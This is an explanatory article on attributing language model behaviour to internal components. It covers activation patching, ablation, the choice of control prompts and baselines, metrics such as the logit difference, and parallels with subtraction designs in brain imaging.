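# Control prompts and baselines in attributing language model behaviour to components

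## What it means to attribute a behaviour to a component

Component attribution is a set of methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network are responsible for an output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained models into steps a person can follow. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines it as scoring each component by how much it contributes to the output on a particular input. A component can be a single neuron, a larger block of the network or a direction in the space of the model's internal activity, as long as a researcher can measure or change it separately from the rest.

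To compute the score, a researcher runs the model unaltered, runs it again with something changed, and takes the difference between the two results. The meaning of that difference depends on what the researcher changed and what they replaced it with. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that practices vary widely and that the field has not agreed on which is best.

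### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input text, such as "The Colosseum is in", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" alone (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer then turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each position changes from layer to layer, and researchers call this running state the residual stream.

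Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads bring in information from the same position and earlier ones, so the state at "in" can come to reflect the word "Colosseum". The MLP block works on one position at a time. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the next token is chosen using these probabilities.

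Because the stream is a sum, one head's contribution is a term that a researcher can remove or replace, but the researcher must take care to isolate that term. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, the heads in a layer send their outputs through a shared projection that mixes them before they reach the stream. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code meant to set one head to zero and found that it instead erased a slice of the stream update after the mixing, which combined output from all the heads in the layer. On a simple word-copying task, the scores from this code had a correlation of 0.057 with the scores from a corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

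Even a correct removal alters the stream that every later component receives, so those components may compute something different. The change at the output therefore includes any changes in later components as well as the loss of the removed component itself.

### Behaviour, capability and computation

A behaviour is what the model outputs on a given prompt or kind of prompt, such as "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in". A capability is success across a range of inputs, such as naming the right city for most landmarks however the user words the question. A computation is the series of internal steps that leads from the input to the output. People often conflate these, which matters for attribution because a component can affect one answer without being responsible for a general skill.

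One correct answer is weak evidence of capability, since a model may have seen that exact sentence many times in training. Even a long run of correct answers can mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models that other researchers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map they reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers.

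A capability also does not reveal the computation behind it. The same textbook reports evidence that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that each handle a narrow numerical pattern, rather than a single general procedure. The outputs of the two would look alike over the range that the rules cover. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the general point that systems can produce the same outputs from the same inputs despite very different internal organisation and causal structure.

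Cognitive scientists call this the gap between performance and competence, and either can occur without the other. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails from anxiety. According to the paper, researchers who study language models are wary of the first case but mostly overlook the second. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites a related complaint by Harding and Sharadin that evaluations of machine learning models often blur the distinction.

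Claims about a model's computation therefore require changing its internal state as well as examining it. An example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, and it could recover the positions of the pieces. This result didn't establish whether the model used that information or whether the probe had computed the board itself. The researchers then edited the model's internal representation of the board, and the predicted moves became legal for the edited board instead of the real one. Van Duijn and colleagues treat this result, together with a later study that recovered the board with a simpler linear probe, as evidence about behaviour, representation and mechanism.

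Huang ranks the possible claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Changing a component and seeing the output change establishes an intervention effect, but not what the component computes.

### The effect as a subtraction

The basic quantity is simple:

effect of a component = metric in the intact run − metric in the altered run

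The metric is any number that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A positive effect means the component supported the behaviour, and a negative effect means the component worked against it. Some papers reverse the order of subtraction. Li and Janson subtract the intact run's metric from the altered run's, but their metric is a loss, where higher is worse, so a positive number still means the alteration made the model perform worse.

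A common metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Suppose that after "The Colosseum is in" the model gives "Rome" a logit of 14 and "Paris" a logit of 9, a difference of 5. A researcher then alters one attention head, and the logits become 12 and 10, a difference of 2. The effect of the head is 5 − 2 = 3.

Accuracy would have missed this, because "Rome" ranks first in both runs. Accuracy can miss effects in real measurements too. On Huang's copying task, GPT-2 small was right 99.5% of the time, so a head could matter a good deal without changing many answers. On an arithmetic task, the model was right 0.0% of the time, so nothing could lower its accuracy.

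Probabilities have a different drawback, because the same change in logits can change a probability by a lot or a little, depending on where it starts. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only two tokens, reducing the logit difference in favour of "Rome" from 5 to 2 would lower the probability of "Rome" from 99.3% to 88.1%, a fall of about 11 percentage points. Reducing the difference by another 3, to −1, would lower the probability to 26.9%, a fall of 61 points. A reduction from 8 to 5 would lower it by less than one point.

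In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference most among the usual metrics, partly because it cancels effects common to both answers. For example, a component that raises the logit of every city name by 2 doesn't change the difference between "Rome" and "Paris". The metric is therefore useful for studying how the model picks which city to name, but it misses this component's role in getting the model to name a city at all.

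The logit difference also corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. Each token has its own unembedding vector, and subtracting the vector for "Paris" from the vector for "Rome" gives this direction, *d*. If a head adds the vector *v* to the stream at the last position, its direct contribution to the logit difference is the inner product *v · d*, apart from a normalisation step before the unembedding. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how this quantity changes between conditions. A head's direct contribution can differ from the effect of altering the head. In the example above, a head with an effect of 3 might contribute only 1 directly and the other 2 through later components that depend on it.

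### Three things called a baseline

The altered run needs a reference point, and papers use "the baseline" to mean several different things. An example of an attribution claim is that a certain head helps the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

The control prompt is the text a researcher compares with the first prompt. One suitable control is "The Louvre is in", because the model should now answer "Paris" while the grammar and the kind of question stay the same. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) studies how instructions placed before a conversation change a model's internal activity. Its "no-prompt baseline", a run without those instructions, is a control in this sense.

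The replacement value is whatever a researcher substitutes for the head's output while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". It might be a vector of zeros, in which case no other prompt is needed. The "zero head-output baseline" in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) is a replacement value.

Control components are other parts of the model that receive the same treatment. If overwriting the chosen head lowers the logit difference by 3, it helps to overwrite a random head for comparison, since damage anywhere in the model might lower it. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the top five heads for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B by about 41%. Zeroing five random heads cut it by about 6%, with a standard deviation almost as large. Most of the drop therefore depended on which five heads were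 zeroed. Huang, too, calls randomly drawn heads baselines.

Control prompts, replacement values and control components each guard against a different mistake. A badly chosen control prompt can leave the researcher measuring the wrong difference between two inputs. A badly chosen replacement value can break the model in ways that have little to do with the component's job. Without control components, a researcher can mistake the model's ordinary fragility for evidence that the component is important. A paper that reports a result "relative to baseline" may have dealt with only one of the three. "Baseline" also means the intact run in Huang's formula, and the reference input in Integrated Gradients, a method for scoring parts of the input.

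### One activation patch, step by step

Much of the confusion comes from activation patching, which takes a component's activation from a run on the control prompt and inserts it into a run on the target prompt, which shows the behaviour under study. A single patch needs two prompts and three runs of the model. Here the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the control prompt is "The Louvre is in". Many papers call these the clean and corrupted prompts.

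1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". Say it is 5.
2. Run the model on "The Louvre is in", record the same logit difference, and save the activation of the chosen component at the chosen position. Since the model now prefers "Paris", say the difference is −5.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" again, but when the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the saved one. Let everything after that point run as usual, and record the logit difference. Say it is 2.

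The effect of the patch is 5 − 2 = 3. The two unpatched runs differ by 10, so the patch moved the output 30% of the way from "Rome" to "Paris". The researcher then repeats the third step for other components and positions to find which have large effects. For the positions to correspond, the two prompts should match token for token as closely as possible, which is hard when one landmark's name takes four tokens and another's takes two.

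The copy can also go the other way, from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, to measure how far it restores the answer "Rome". Van Duijn and colleagues give the usual score for this direction, which is the patched run's metric minus the control run's, divided by the target run's metric minus the control run's. Their metric is the probability of the target answer, but logit differences also work. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. If the gap between the target and control runs is 10 and a patch into the Louvre run raises the logit difference from −5 to −1, the score is 4/10, or 0.4.

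A patch can score 0.5 without restoring any of the behaviour. If it only damages the model, so that the model no longer favours either city, the logit difference goes to 0 and the score is 0.5, as if half of the behaviour had been restored. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and advise checking the logits of the individual answers. If the logit for "Rome" did not rise, the patch did not restore the behaviour.

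Lincroft and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", took the residual stream state at layer 20 and one token position, and inserted it at the final token of "Colosseum" in "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". So the output depended on information in that state, which a researcher could not conclude just from finding the information there. They point out that the patch does not establish that the model holds the information only at that site, or that the site matters for other pairs of prompts. And because the residual stream is a sum of components' outputs, patching all of it does not identify which head or MLP block put the information there.

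The patch also doesn't measure the processing that both prompts require. The model has to process English and recognise a question about location in either case, and whatever it does identically for both cancels out in the subtraction. A different control prompt would change what cancels out, and therefore what the patch measures.

Two other families of methods use the same kind of comparison. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or some other value to remove its contribution, and measures what the model loses. A contrast direction is the vector difference between a model's mean activations on two sets of prompts. Researchers can measure, add or remove this vector.

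## How a matched control prompt isolates part of a computation

Because processing common to both prompts cancels out, patching can only reveal a component whose activation differs between them. If *a(x)* is the component's activation on the target prompt and *a(x′)* its activation on the control prompt, and the difference is small, the effect of the patch is approximately

effect ≈ (*a(x)* − *a(x′)*) · *g*

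where *g* is the gradient of the metric, or how quickly the metric changes as the activation changes. A component can therefore score zero because the metric is insensitive to the difference, which is a fact about the model. It can also score zero because the control prompt left no difference, which is a fact about the researcher's choice of prompt.

Choosing a control prompt thus means choosing which question to test. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) write in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the control "essentially defines the task".

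### Three controls for the Colosseum

The activations on "The Colosseum is in" reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest three comparisons that each change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

| Target prompt | Control prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | Handling of the landmark and recall of its location |
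| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | Where the model stores the language of the prompt |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | What determines which attribute of the landmark the model recalls |

Suppose one MLP block retrieves the city for a landmark and works the same way for English and Italian text. Its output would differ between the Colosseum and the Louvre, so the Louvre control could show a large effect. With the Italian control, the block would retrieve Rome in both runs, and its effect would be close to zero. A researcher who ran only the Italian control might wrongly conclude that the block has no role in recalling the fact.

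The same limit applies to comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching can find components that deal with which leader the sentence names, but not those that detect that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts.

### Controls for indirect object identification

The indirect object identification (IOI) task allows finer distinctions. The model receives "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped a circuit in GPT-2 small, a set of attention heads that they claimed carry out this task together. Other researchers have since used the task to test patching methods.

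The sentence has three slots for names, which a researcher can fill in different ways. The table gives the controls that Heimersheim and Nanda list, with the correct answer for each.

| Change | Names in the control | Correct answer | Property the pair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (target prompt) | John, Mary … John | Mary | |
| Change a name's value | John, Alice … John | Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
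| Swap the roles | John, Mary … Mary | John | The value and position of the indirect object |
| Swap the positions | Mary, John … Mary | John | The value of the indirect object, but not its position |
| Remove the repetition | John, Mary … Alice | None | What is specific to IOI, such as a name occurring twice |
| Change all the names | Alice, Bob … Charlie | None | All the relevant components |

Swapping the roles and swapping the positions both change the answer from "Mary" to "John", but only swapping the roles moves the answer from the second slot to the first. A head that signals "the answer is the second name" would therefore change its activation only when the roles swap, while a head that carries the name "Mary" would change in both cases. A researcher needs both controls to tell these heads apart.

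Narrow changes like these are useful for exploration, when a researcher patches components one at a time to find out what each does. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words. If the control replaces both words at random, the head and the neuron both matter. If it replaces only "Peace", the head still copies "Nobel", so patching it has no effect, which indicates that the head depends only on the first word.

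To confirm a proposed circuit, a researcher replaces all activations outside it with activations from the control prompt and checks that the behaviour survives. This test needs a control that differs widely from the target. If both prompts contain the same names, for example, components outside the circuit that carry those names keep their normal activations, so the circuit can pass the test while relying on components it leaves out. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend a broad set of control prompts that varies everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle.

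### Random noise or a similar word

Adding random noise to a prompt's vectors is a convenient alternative to writing a control prompt, because it works on any sentence. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used this method to study factual recall. They added noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restored activations from the run without noise to see which ones brought the answer back. They concluded that recall takes place mainly in early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject.

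Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how far such conclusions depend on the noise by comparing it with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts, with the prompts in each pair having the same number of tokens but different answers, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with replacement. Across the window sizes they tried, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the replacement peak. When they restored one layer at a time, the middle layers showed a weak peak or none with either method, so the sharp localisation also depended on restoring several layers together.

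On IOI, the choice changed which heads looked important. Zhang and Nanda altered only the second "John", either adding noise or replacing it with "Mary", then restored one head at a time, averaging over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the metric, each method detected six of the thirteen heads they were looking for in the known circuit, but not the same six. Replacement detected one of the three name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and noise detected none. Replacement detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and noise detected two. Noise detected one of the two duplicate token heads, which signal that a name has occurred before, and replacement detected neither.

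Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives misleading results because it produces inputs unlike anything in the model's training, so later components stop working normally. For example, on ordinary IOI prompts the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After replacement, they did the same with the roles of the two names swapped. After noise, they split their attention between the correct name (0.26) and the other name (0.21).

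This damage also affected what patching could restore. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads after replacement, the logit difference recovered fully, with a score of 1.04. After noise, the same patch scored only 0.49, so using noise alone would lead a researcher to underestimate these heads. One duplicate token head appeared to work against the right answer under noise, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

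The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right answer, so a patch has nothing to restore.

Replacement sometimes gives sharper peaks than noise, however. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Zhang and Nanda found that replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. The two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the noise results on factual recall are false, and part of the gap may exist because the methods measure different things. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum still leaves a famous landmark in the sentence, so any processing common to landmarks cancels out. Heavy noise can remove the landmark altogether, and the comparison then includes that processing.

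The choice of which word to change mattered too. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", every combination of metric and method missed at least two of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every combination found all three name movers, but none detected the S-inhibition heads. This is probably because steering the name movers to the right position cannot recover Mary's name once it is gone from the sentence. The two experiments used the same model and task, but a researcher would have called different heads responsible in each.

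### Several controls for one task

Some recent studies use this sensitivity deliberately, with several controls that each isolate one part of a task. To answer a multiple-choice question, for instance, a model must pick the right option and then output its letter. Wong and colleagues gave two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, questions that stated an object's colour and then asked for that colour, with options such as (A) white and (B) grey. They also used school science questions. One type of control changed the letter attached to the correct option, and another moved the correct text to a different option.

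Wong and colleagues trained a probe to identify the winning option from the model's activations, then shuffled the letters labelling the options. Just after the last option, the probe's output matched the position of the correct text, whichever letter it now had. Close to the answer, the output matched the letter. They conclude that the models first settle on an option and later attach a letter to it.

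The patching results support the later stage more strongly. Restoring the information that the probe used had almost no effect at the position just after the options, but a large effect at the opening bracket before the answer. The early choice is present in the activations, but this patch did not show that it controls the answer.

Another patch by Wong and colleagues shows why a single control may not be enough. They took the whole state at the line break after an option in the target prompt and inserted it into the control, at the option with either the same text or the same letter. The table gives the recovery scores, computed from the logit of the target's answer.

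| Model | Control | Matched by text | Matched by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Letter moved | 1.02 | 0.937 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Text moved | 0.702 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letter moved | 0.760 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text moved | 0.713 | 0.910 |

Moving the text showed that the choice of where to insert the state made a large difference in Llama, where the state transferred well only to an option with the same text. In Qwen, matching by letter worked better. Moving only the letter would have made this choice seem to matter little in either model.

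A researcher can also use a series of controls, each keeping more of the target than the last. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, works out a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might list several countries with their capitals and end with a new country. They patched the information passing from the example answers to the final position, where the model produces its answer.

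The model largely lost the ability to do the task when this information came from a prompt of random words. It stayed accurate when the information came from other correct country and capital pairs, so the connection did not need to carry the specific words. Bakalova and colleagues then used real countries and capitals in wrong pairings, such as France with London. With mismatched pairs like these, the model failed on four of the five tasks, so the connection carried the relation between the words as well as their type. On the fifth task, matching people to sports, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy, so the types of words were enough.

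*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applies the approach to multi-step reasoning. The prompts contain facts, if-then rules and a few worked examples, and the model writes out a chain of deductions. At each step it must choose a known fact as a premise, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. Nguyen and colleagues built four types of control.

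| What the control changes | Decision it alters | Heads it is meant to locate |
|---|---|---|
| A fact used in the reasoning | Which premise to choose | Reading facts; selecting a premise |
| Two rules, so that a different one fits the known facts | Whether to stop adding premises | Reading rule conditions; matching them to known facts |
| The condition of a rule used in the reasoning | Which rule to choose | Reading rules; selecting a rule |
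| The search strategy in the worked examples | Which premise to choose | Reading the strategy; carrying it out |

For each type, they patched heads either at the changed text, to find "reading" heads, or just before the decision, to find "decision" heads. In all four models they tested, the reading heads were concentrated in earlier layers. Choosing a rule depended on few heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

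The order of the layers is partly a result of the design. A head at the changed text can affect the decision only if a head in a later layer passes its information on, so the reading heads had to come before at least some others. Removing the heads gives stronger evidence that they matter. When Nguyen and colleagues zeroed the heads for the first three types of control, about 3% of the total, accuracy on the reasoning steps fell almost to zero in every model. Zeroing the same share of random heads reduced accuracy much less. Removing the selected heads also lowered scores on a general knowledge test more than removing random ones did, so the selected heads are not used only for deduction.

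### What a good pair needs

Matching the two prompts token for token takes some planning. For a task about years, Zhang and Nanda used only years that the model splits into two two-digit tokens. Bakalova and colleagues gave each random replacement the same number of tokens as the original. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the search strategy in their worked examples, they kept the new chain of reasoning the same length as the old one.

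The format should match too, including punctuation, separators and the order of the parts. Otherwise a patch may include the effect of a change in layout. However, matching the format means the comparison reveals nothing about the format itself. Bakalova and colleagues kept the separators between examples in all their controls and found that the only information needed from the separators was that the template was present. Earlier researchers had found that performance fell when they set connections through the separators to zero. Both results can be right, since zeroing a connection also removes the information that a template is present.

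Each prompt should have a definite answer, so that a researcher can compare the same two logits in every run. A noised prompt has no definite answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to use the wrong answer from the replacement prompt. The metric must also be able to rise and fall measurably. When they replaced all three names in the IOI sentence, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Two heads in the circuit are known to lower the logit of the right name, but they could hardly lower that probability any further, so the probability metric failed to detect them, although the logit difference still did.

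A matched control prompt should change only one factor, though this may require several edits. If a prompt states a fact and later repeats it in a summary of what is known, changing only the first mention would create a contradiction, and the measurement would include the model's response to it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore changed both mentions. Their control for the decision to stop adding premises disables one rule and enables another, because disabling the first alone would leave the model with no valid next step.

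Finally, a researcher should check that the model gives the expected answer on both prompts. In their arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda discarded every prompt that the model got wrong. Bakalova and colleagues chose tasks on which the model scored between 88% and 100%. Without this check, the recovery score can be misleading, because its denominator is the gap in logit difference between the target and control runs. If the logit difference is 0.5 on the target and 0 on the control, a patch that adds 0.4 scores 0.8, but it would score only 0.04 if the gap were 10.

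### When the control is a deletion

Removing an instruction is an easy way to make a control, but it changes much more than the content of the instruction. *The System Prompt Illusion* uses a no-prompt baseline to measure the share of layers in which an instruction noticeably changed the pattern of activations, across 17 models. In the 14 smaller models, instructions to adopt a persona changed 50.3% of layers on average, and safety instructions changed 7.3%.

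One of the persona instructions was to answer as a Shakespearean actor. Deleting it removes the persona, but also removes a command and moves the user's question earlier in the prompt. The deleted tokens have no counterparts in the control run. If the software that formats the conversation adds a default instruction when the developer supplies none, the control still contains an instruction.

The paper argues that length does not explain its results, since safety instructions averaged 15.0 tokens and persona instructions 13.8. This rules out length as the reason for the gap between those two groups. The overall correlation between length and effect was 0.400 (p = 0.505). That p-value is what five data points would give, one for each category of instruction, and five are too few to show that length has no effect.

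The paper also reports a patching test on coding questions. In 16 of the 17 models, inserting activations from the run without instructions changed the output more at the five most affected layers than at the five least affected. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a patch changes little where the two runs already have similar activations. The result was still not completely guaranteed, because the similarity measure ignores some differences, such as a uniform change of scale.

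A neutral instruction is a better control than no instruction. The study tested four minimal prompts, including "You are an AI", which changed 4.9% of layers on average. One of the four was an empty string, which is nearly the same as no prompt. If it changed nothing, the other three averaged about 6.5%. Compared with these prompts, persona instructions still have a large effect, but most of the 7.3% for safety instructions could come from adding any short instruction.

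## When the control prompt cancels the computation under study

Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any component that does the same thing on both prompts, such as one that determines from "is the leader of" that the answer should be a country. Such a component scores exactly zero, the same as one that does nothing, even if the model could never answer without it.

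Epidemiologists call a related mistake overmatching. In a case-control study, they compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. If they are studying whether smoking causes lung cancer and match each patient with a healthy person whose clothes smell equally of smoke, both groups will have about the same number of smokers and the study will show little effect. An overmatched control prompt likewise runs the computation that the researcher wants to locate, while an undermatched one differs from the target in ways unrelated to that computation. The Biden prompt is a good control for studying how the model tells leaders apart, but it is overmatched for studying why it answers with a country.

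The logit difference between "Germany" and "America" would also hide C, since it cancels anything that raises both logits equally. To study C, a researcher could use "Angela Merkel is the author of" as the control and compare the logit of "Germany" with the logit of a word that might begin a book title, such as "the".

### A sum and three possible controls

A hypothetical model needs three components to answer the prompt "37 + 45 =". The digit reader outputs the numbers in the prompt. The recogniser outputs 1 if the prompt asks for a sum and 0 otherwise. The adder outputs the sum divided by ten when the recogniser outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. On this prompt the adder outputs 8.2, and the model answers "82".

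One possible control is another sum, "26 + 31 =". Patching the digit reader makes the adder work on 26 and 31, so the model answers "57". Patching the adder changes its output from 8.2 to 5.7, which also makes the model answer "57". Patching therefore detects the adder, even though the adder also runs on the control prompt, because its output differs between the two prompts. The recogniser outputs 1 on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing.

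A control prompt that lists the numbers, "37 , 45 ,", has the same number of symbols as the original. With this control, the recogniser's output goes from 1 to 0, which switches off the adder, and patching the adder directly takes its output from 8.2 to 0. The digit reader outputs the same numbers as before and scores zero. With unrelated prose, such as "The cat slept all", all three components change.

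Many methods average a component's activations over each set of prompts before subtracting, and this can hide the adder too. Suppose the target sums have the answers 82, 57 and 41, and the control sums have the answers 75, 60 and 45. The adder's average output is 60 in both sets, so the difference is zero, although the adder ran on all six prompts and gave a different answer on each. Averaging the effects of patches would avoid this problem, because each patch moves the model away from the right answer before the researcher takes any average.

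The table shows which components each comparison would find.

| Control | Method | Recogniser | Adder | Digit reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another sum | Patching one pair | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other sums in the same range | Difference of averages | No | No | No |
| List of the same numbers | Patching one pair | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lists of the same numbers | Difference of averages | Yes | Usually | No |
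| Unrelated prose | Patching one pair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated prose | Difference of averages | Yes | Usually | Usually |

The "usually" entries depend on how a component represents numbers. If the adder gave positive outputs for large sums and negative outputs for small ones, its average output could be close to zero, the same as when it is idle, and even a comparison with lists would miss it.

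When the control prompts are other sums and the method uses averages, it finds nothing in this model, which is the worst case. Researchers come close to this when they look for arithmetic units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, since the model may add in both. They would find units that respond to difficulty or to the size of the numbers, and could miss the units that add.

### Subtraction in the study of the brain

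Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed how quickly people reacted to a signal, both when they simply had to respond and when they first had to tell two signals apart and choose a response. He subtracted the first time from the second to estimate how long the extra mental steps took.

Brain imaging researchers adopted the same logic. They scan people during a demanding task and a simpler control task, subtract the control activity from the activity during the demanding task, and attribute the difference to whatever the demanding task adds. This works only if adding a step to a task leaves the existing steps unchanged, an assumption called pure insertion.

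Friston and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, argued that pure insertion does not hold for the brain. To test it, they separately varied whether people saw objects or colours and whether they named them or only looked. A region on the underside of the temporal lobe responded when people recognised objects, and its response depended strongly on whether they were also retrieving the object's name. Retrieving a name alone did not activate the region. A researcher who compared naming colours with looking at colours would therefore have concluded that the region played no part in naming, although it did when people named objects.

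We have little reason to expect pure insertion in a transformer either, because an extra step in an early layer can change what later components compute.

Rest can be a poor control in brain-scanning studies of memory, even though it includes no task. Stark and Squire (2001), in *When zero is not zero*, measured activity in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming memories. Activity there was substantially higher during rest than during several simple tasks, such as judging whether digits were odd or even. With rest as the baseline, activity during memory tasks could appear reduced, absent or even negative.

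For example, if a region's activity is 105 during a memory task, 105 at rest and 100 during the odd-or-even task, the memory effect is 0 measured against rest and 5 measured against the odd-or-even task. Rest can hide the effect because people keep thinking after a task ends. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* lists memory consolidation and inner speech among the processes that occur during rest, even when it lasts only three seconds.

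Rest is also an undermatched control. *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* points out that a passive baseline requires no particular perception, movement or thought, so subtracting it from a language task leaves all of these in the result. A control can therefore be too different from the task in some respects and too similar in others. For example, if a page of prose used as a control for arithmetic mentions that a man born in 1950 retired at 65, the model may well do a sum while reading it.

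In clinical brain imaging, *A Guide to Designing a Memory fMRI Paradigm for Pre-surgical Evaluation* recommends a baseline task that requires attention, language and movement, so that these cancel out, but does not activate the hippocampus. These requirements are hard to meet together, because the more closely a task resembles remembering, the more likely it is to involve memory.

### Separating a task from its format

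A factorial design, the alternative that Friston and colleagues proposed, varies two factors independently and tests every combination. Suppose a model receives two numbers and must either add them or copy the first one, and that the numbers appear either as digits or as words. A component's activity can be written as

*a* = *b* + *T·t* + *F·f* + *I·t·f*

where *t* is 1 for adding and 0 for copying, and *f* is 1 for digits and 0 for words. The base *b* is activity common to all four prompts. *T* is the task term, or what adding contributes when the numbers are words. *F* is the format term, or what digits contribute when the task is copying. *I* is the interaction, the extra activity when the model adds numbers written as digits.

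Suppose *b* = 1, *T* = 2, *F* = 3 and *I* = 6.

| | Words | Digits | Digits minus words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Add | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Add minus copy | 2 | 8 | 6 |

A researcher who compares adding digits with copying words gets 12 − 1 = 11, which mixes the task, the format and the interaction. Copying digits is a better control because it matches the format, but the difference, 12 − 4 = 8, still combines the task term with the interaction. A component that contributed 8 to addition in any format would give the same result. With all four prompts, the researcher finds that adding contributes 8 with digits but only 2 with words, so the interaction is 8 − 2 = 6. Under pure insertion, the two differences would be equal.

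The average of the two, (8 + 2)/2 = 5, is the main effect of the task. Friston and colleagues used main effects to describe what a process contributes by itself and interactions to describe how processes combine. Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, added a conjunction test for activity that several comparisons share. The component in the table would pass because adding raises its activity in both formats.

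Whether an interaction exists can depend on the metric. If the task and the format each add 3 to a logit difference, the four prompts give 0, 3, 3 and 6, and there is no interaction. With only two possible answers, these correspond to probabilities of 50%, 95.3%, 95.3% and 99.8%. Changing the task then raises the probability by 45 percentage points in one format but by less than 5 in the other, because the probability there is already close to 100%. A researcher who used probabilities would report a large interaction that is absent from the logit differences.

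A factorial design also can't recover the role of anything that all four prompts need. In this example, the model must always answer with a number. A component that ensures this might output 20 on every prompt, and its task, format and interaction terms would all be zero because *b* cancels out of every subtraction.

### Off-by-one addition

Some experiments deliberately use a control that shares most of the task. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". To follow the pattern and answer "7", a model has to add the numbers and then add one more. The control was ordinary addition, "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=", where the answer is "6". Both prompts require adding 3 and 3, so the comparison isolates how the model infers and applies the extra step.

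In Google's Gemma-2 9B, Ye and colleagues identified six attention heads that carry the extra step from the examples to the final equals sign. They replaced the outputs of these heads with the same heads' outputs on the ordinary addition prompts. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

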